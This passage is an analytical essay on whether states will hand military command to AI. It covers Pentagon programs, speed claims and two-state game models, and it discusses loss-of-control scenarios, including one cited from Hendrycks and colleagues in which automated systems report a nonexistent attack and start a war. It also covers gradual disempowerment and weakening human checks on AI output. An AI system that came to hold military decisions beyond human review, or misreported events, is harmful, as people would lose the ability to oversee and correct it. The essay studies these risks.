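The services compete for this money and for the roles that come with it. Secretary Troy Meink writes in the foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that carrying out the strategy is essential to American dominance in air and space. All the services now face a new rival. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, as Peniston reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). It would bring scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a service.

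*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for the new command by January 7 and have the command running by October 1, 2027. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces. That mission does not include handing decisions to machines, despite the command's name.

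Politicians gain from the promise of easy victories. Hegseth named the effort to set up the command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which outnumbered English archers defeated French knights. He compared their longbows to cheap drones that could beat expensive weapons. Vincent adds that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War. A politician who can promise a victory like Agincourt has less need to talk about taxes, casualties or how the war will end.

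### The ideal of efficient war

People who don't stand to profit from speed can also overrate it, because their institution measures success that way. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue that Western militaries have come to treat war as something they can calculate and optimize. The article, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, distinguishes efficiency (saving time and labor) from efficacy (achieving the war's aim). A military can become more efficient and still fail to achieve its aim.

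Barrett-Taylor and Wilde also regard efficiency as a cover for institutional power, because the people who run the targeting process decide which information counts. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army sent Human Terrain Teams to study local societies. Their findings were hard to quantify, and commands largely set them aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over. A headquarters that judges itself by targets struck will regard any faster targeting system as a success, whether or not it helps end the war.

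The article is weaker on whether efficient targeting works. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde point out that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza dragged on despite heavy use of targeting technology, but such technology can be useful without ending a war. Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Russian supply trucks suggests that targeting can achieve more than they allowed. They also write almost entirely about targeting and say little about who should choose a war's aims.

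### Who wanted Igloo White

Academics contributed early ideas for Igloo White, so the program was not simply a case of soldiers and contractors exaggerating to win budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the idea to January 1966, when Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, proposed a barrier across Vietnam and Laos. If the barrier stopped North Vietnamese troops and supplies, the United States could stop bombing the North. Scientists from Harvard and MIT also approached McNamara with technical ideas.

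The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the barrier would need six or seven divisions and might take four years. The senior commanders in the Pacific also opposed it. McNamara turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government. In August, 47 of them reported that parts of the system could use equipment that was available or nearly available, and might be ready about a year after approval. McNamara sent their report to the Joint Chiefs but appointed a general to build the barrier before they replied.

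McNamara acted because he had lost faith in the bombing, not for profit. The scientists underestimated how much development the equipment needed, and overconfidence explains that mistake at least as well as money does.

The opponents had interests of their own. The Air Force and the Navy were running the bombing that the barrier was supposed to replace, and the Marines had to divert troops to build the part in South Vietnam. But they were right that the project would be harder than the scientists expected. The Air Force, which had opposed the plan most strongly, later operated the part that survived and issued the disputed truck counts.

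### What skeptics stand to lose

Today's skeptics have interests too. Officers would lose authority if machines took over command, and the smaller staffs that Jensen and Strohmeyer favor would mean fewer posts. The five largest American arms makers, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, could lose sales if the Pentagon bought fewer large ships and aircraft and more software and cheap drones. These companies lobbied the Pentagon long before venture investors did, and Schwarz says the investors copied their methods. But Lockheed Martin and RTX have set up venture funds, so they may profit whichever side is right.

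A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Palantir had a strong motive to exaggerate what Maven could do, yet Central Command relied on it in the war against Iran, as described in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Skeptics' claims also have to be judged apart from their motives. Hunter and Bowen's claim about the limits of machine reasoning has become less convincing because the models improved, regardless of what the two stood to gain or lose.

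### Testing a speed claim

A buyer can test a speed claim without knowing who made it, first by checking when the timing starts and stops. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool that covers one step of a strike. If software drafts target options in ten seconds instead of 30 minutes, that step is 180 times as fast, but by Amdahl's law a four-hour strike becomes only 1.14 times as fast.

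The buyer also needs to know how many of the options were usable, and whether the people in the comparison had proper training and ordinary software. The right comparison for a claim about automated command is a commander who has the same software but must still approve the plan.

Contracts can make it expensive for companies to exaggerate speed. If the Pentagon holds back $40 million of a $100 million payment until an independent trial confirms the promised speed, a company that privately gives itself a 90 percent chance of passing would lose $4 million on average. A company that gives itself a 20 percent chance would lose $32 million on average, so it has good reason to promise less.

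## Whether military rivalry would force states to hand command to AI

A government that doubts every promise about machine-speed war can still automate command because it fears a rival will do so first. Several writers on AI risk think this kind of pressure could lead people to lose control of their own armed forces.

### The argument from competition

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a vicious circle in which AI speeds up combat, people struggle to make good decisions in time, and militaries give AI more of the decisions, which speeds up combat again. In a story illustrating this, officials start by asking AI for advice and find that it decides better than they do. A new weapon then shortens the time to respond to an attack, so they let software retaliate by itself. Leaders would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't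 trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually a system reports an attack that never happened, starting a war that ends before anyone has worked out how it began.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, makes a more cautious case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He rejects the term "arms race", partly because military AI was then only about 0.7 percent of the American defense budget. (The Pentagon has since asked for far more, though mostly for drones and supply.) He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and push them to respond. He quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

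Scharre compares the danger to the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs have caused. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt a war. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he predicts that militaries will respond to drone swarms by adding autonomy until people can no longer supervise all of it and have to trust it. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, however, he said that war might take several decades to outpace human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing to build AI far more capable than people would speed up the automation of warfare and make crises harder to manage.

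Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think firms and governments will replace people with machines wherever machines are more competitive, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." On this view, states that rely on people for defense would fall behind states that give AI more power.

This kind of selection works faster in business than in war. A company that automates badly may lose customers within months to a competitor that automates well. Major powers seldom fight each other, so an army can go decades without learning that its command system is poor, and between wars states copy what they believe works.

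### A model with two states

A simple model shows when competition would force a state to automate command. Let *a* be the advantage a state gains by automating command when its rival keeps human command, and *e* the harm a state suffers from errors and lost control under automated command. In each cell, the first payoff is State A's and the second is State B's.

| | B keeps human command | B delegates to machines |
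|---|---|---|
| A keeps human command | 0, 0 | −*a*, *a* − *e* |
| A delegates to machines | *a* − *e*, −*a* | −*e*, −*e* |

If B keeps human command, A gets *a* − *e* by delegating and 0 by keeping human command too. If B delegates, A gets −*e* by delegating too and −*a* by keeping human command. In both cases, A does better by delegating only if *a* is greater than *e*, and the same is true for B.

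If *a* is 2 and *e* is 5, a state that delegates alone ends up at −3 and leaves its rival at −2. The rival is worse off than before, but it would fall further, to −5, if it also delegated. Both states therefore hold back, even if neither trusts the other. This is an exception to the claim that states which resist automation will lose out to those that adopt it.

In the model, the two states are identical and choose only once. The model also counts the harm from errors only against the state that delegates, although a mistaken attack would hurt its rival too. If both states delegated, their systems might provoke each other, and each state's loss could be much greater than 5.

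### How the skeptical case changes the payoffs

The skeptics' arguments about supply, delegation and decision support suggest that *a* is small, and their arguments about deception, jamming and untested software suggest that *e* is large.

A calculation that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to military leaders shows how much these estimates matter. The leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they automate further, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they do not. If automation removed the risk of defeat, they would accept it unless losing control was at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat. But if human command only raised the chance of defeat from 50 to 55 percent, they should refuse to automate further even if losing control was slightly worse than defeat.

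Nobody has measured *a* or *e* for a whole military, and both differ by function. In missile defense, where seconds matter, *a* has exceeded *e* for decades, and navies have automated accordingly. The balance can also change over time. If better models reduced *e* from 5 by one unit a year while *a* stayed at 2, delegation would become advantageous after the third year.

Some rulers have reasons to automate that are unrelated to foreign rivals. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, human officials can build their own power and security forces can refuse orders, and AI would remove both checks if the ruler could control it. If a ruler who fears a coup values removing those checks at 4, delegating alone is worth 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 to him, so he delegates. His rival still does better by keeping human command and losing 2 than by delegating too and losing 5.

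### When believing in the advantage is enough

Now suppose each state wrongly believes that *a* is 6. If the rival holds back, delegating seems to be worth 1 and holding back 0. If the rival delegates, delegating seems to be worth −5 and holding back −6. Both states therefore delegate and end up at −5.

Since *a* is actually 2, either state could reduce its loss from 5 to 2 by going back to human command, provided that better information revealed its error and it still had officers who could do the work. If *a* really were 6, a state that went back alone would lose 6 instead of 5, so the two states would need an agreement to go back together.

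Such a false belief may last a long time, since many of those who describe the advantage gain from exaggerating it.

In this model, a state's choice doesn't depend on what it expects its rival to do. But real governments may fear being the only one without automated command more than they want to be the only one with it. Suppose a state that holds out alone loses 8, while a state that delegates alone still gains only 2, minus costs of 5. If both hold back, neither has reason to switch, because delegating alone would bring −3. If both delegate, neither has reason to go back, because doing so alone would bring −8.

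Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea to a US-China race to build superintelligence. With these numbers, a state should delegate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to delegate. Two governments that both prefer human command could therefore automate it because each expects the other to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives bank runs as an example of how such expectations can come true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, if a state automates command because it expects its rival to, it may give the rival a reason to do the same. But even if both sides believe that automated command wins wars, their belief doesn't make it true.

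Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, applies similar reasoning to cyber conflict, where machine speed seems most likely to matter. He finds that many steps, such as scanning a network, are already so fast that AI would hardly speed them up, though it could speed up slower technical work, such as finding flaws in software. Operations as a whole are often slow because people and bureaucracies have to settle difficult technical and political questions.

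Lohn thinks that giving those decisions to a superhuman machine might not remove the delay, because somebody would still have to find out what the people involved want, including preferences they have not stated. But he warns that an organization could delegate its own operational and strategic decisions to AI because it fears what an adversary might gain by doing so. He thinks this fear may do more to spread AI in such decisions than real improvements in the technology.

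Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and cites no state that has delegated strategic decisions out of fear. But if fear might lead states to automate slow decisions in cyber conflict, it might also lead them to do so in land or naval warfare, where operations are even slower.

Scharre wants governments to counter this fear by telling one another how they test military AI and by not claiming to be in an arms race. But reassurance about command would be hard to verify, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether an officer or a program approves the plans at a command post.

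### Why militaries may hold back

Militaries have strong reasons of their own to keep people in command. Commanders want forces that do what they intend, and an unreliable weapon endangers the soldiers who use it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control because they know that AI makes mistakes.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries of Patriot, a largely automated missile system, shot down friendly aircraft. After the second incident, the military in effect stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion, according to CNAS. Kane and Chaudhry argue that troops will likewise bypass AI systems they have learned not to trust.

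But militaries also tolerate many accidents when they want a new capability. The Pentagon kept the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, after losing four of them and 30 service members during its development. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre reports that the program, under pressure to stay on schedule, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

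An error by an automated commander would also be harder to recognize than a crash or an attack on a friendly aircraft. If a campaign fails, officers can blame the plan, the weather, the troops or the enemy. Even losses that the machine caused may therefore do little to discourage further automation.

### Whether military AI spreads faster than civilian AI

Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and new systems are hard to fit into existing work. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues that this does not apply to armed forces. Sullivan's article for the legal website Lawfare, *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, gives three reasons.

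Competition gives militaries a reason to adopt technology before they understand it well, because they have to plan for what an enemy might do. A hospital, by contrast, has little reason to risk a new treatment when it already has one that works.

Others also bear many of the consequences when militaries fail. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and civilians suffer from mistaken attacks. Sullivan argues that even accurate targeting software can increase civilian deaths. He says Israel's systems increased the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The legal test applies to the expected civilian harm from each strike separately, so the total harm can grow enormously without any strike breaking the law.

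In the two-state model, the people who decide may therefore bear only part of *e*. If a country loses 5 from automated command but its military bears only 1 of that loss, the military will want to delegate even when *a* is 2. Civilian leaders could prevent this by making the military answer for the full loss.

Sullivan's third reason, secrecy, makes that harder. Courts and customers often expose the failures of civilian AI, but outsiders seldom see the data they would need to judge a military system. Kane and Chaudhry describe a similar problem inside the department. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programs. In the latest public tests of Maven, from 2024, the software identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A government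 that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can easily underestimate *e*.

Other writers doubt that military AI is so different. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes AI as a normal technology that bureaucracy slows in the usual ways. She adds that militaries can train and supervise their users more closely than most employers can. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects, and approving one system for a government network can take 12 to 18 months.

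The disagreement is partly about what counts as adoption. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) finds that new AI tools can now reach the battlefield within months, partly because some units adapt commercial software while bypassing official channels. Informal use may therefore spread quickly even if formal programs stay slow. Sullivan's examples mostly concern targeting software and general-purpose AI, and he gives no case of a military letting a machine choose its aims. His argument is therefore better support for predicting that decision support will spread rapidly than for predicting that command will be automated.

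### Losing control without a formal transfer

People could lose much of their command over a military without any government deciding to give it up. Suppose a headquarters automates ten staff functions one after another, such as ranking reports, estimating losses and drafting orders. Each change saves 1 unit of effort and loses 0.5 to errors, so each looks worthwhile. But after the tenth, no officer can do the work without the software. When the software eventually fails, the headquarters loses another 10 units, so the ten changes together have saved 10 and lost 15.

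The staff may lose these skills before machines fully take over. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people have less reason to train for a task they expect machines to do, which makes automation more necessary. An army that expected software to write its campaign plans might stop teaching majors to write them. Its officers would then struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

Approval can also become a formality, as on Hill and Gerras's conveyor belt. A commander who spends five hours a week reviewing ten plans has 30 minutes for each. If the number of plans grows by half every year, the commander will have about four minutes for each after five years. American intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, according to Kane and Chaudhry. At that rate, a team of 20 reviewers would have 72 seconds for each decision.

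Some recent research suggests that people check AI less carefully as they get used to it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports a Wharton School finding that users of language models spend less and less time checking the answers, and sometimes rely on answers they know are wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These studies did not test trained staffs at war, and the West Point cadets who identified aircraft accepted bad advice less often than the public did.

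Relying on a machine is often sensible, too. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep their hands off the control stick because the computer handles the launch more safely. Kahn uses this example to argue that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make a system safe. But the Navy can test the launch computer repeatedly in conditions it understands, which nobody can do with a war plan.

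Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies push back. People notice harm, organize against it and sometimes reverse a trend. The military's withdrawal of Patriot in 2003 is a small example. But after the strike on the school at Minab, Central Command responded mainly by having Maven do more of the checking. That may well prevent similar mistakes, but it also makes the staff more dependent on the software.

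Growing dependence needs much weaker conditions than formally automated command.

| | Formally automated command | Growing dependence on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| How it comes about | A government authorizes software to set tasks and approve plans | Staffs follow the software more often and check it less |
| What drives it | Belief that human approval loses wars | Convenience, workload and lost skills |
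| Whether people can see it happening | Yes, within the government, because it requires a decision | Often not, because people still sign the orders |
| How far the skeptical case counts against it | A good deal, by lowering *a* and raising *e* | Very little |

Most of the skeptics' arguments concern formally automated command. A slow campaign gives a commander time to question a recommendation, but the commander may not use it. A hierarchy limits how many decisions reach each officer, but every officer may consult the same model. Skeptics even encourage some dependence on AI when they propose decision support and machine control as alternatives to automated command.

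Kane and Chaudhry want researchers to measure how carefully operators check AI output at the pace of real operations. A headquarters could do this by hiding ten flawed plans among the genuine ones in each year's exercises. If the staff caught nine in the first year and only four in the third, people would be giving up command in practice while keeping all their formal authority. Counting how often commanders accept the software's plans would not show this, because a commander who accepts 99 plans out of 100 may have excellent software or may have stopped reading them.
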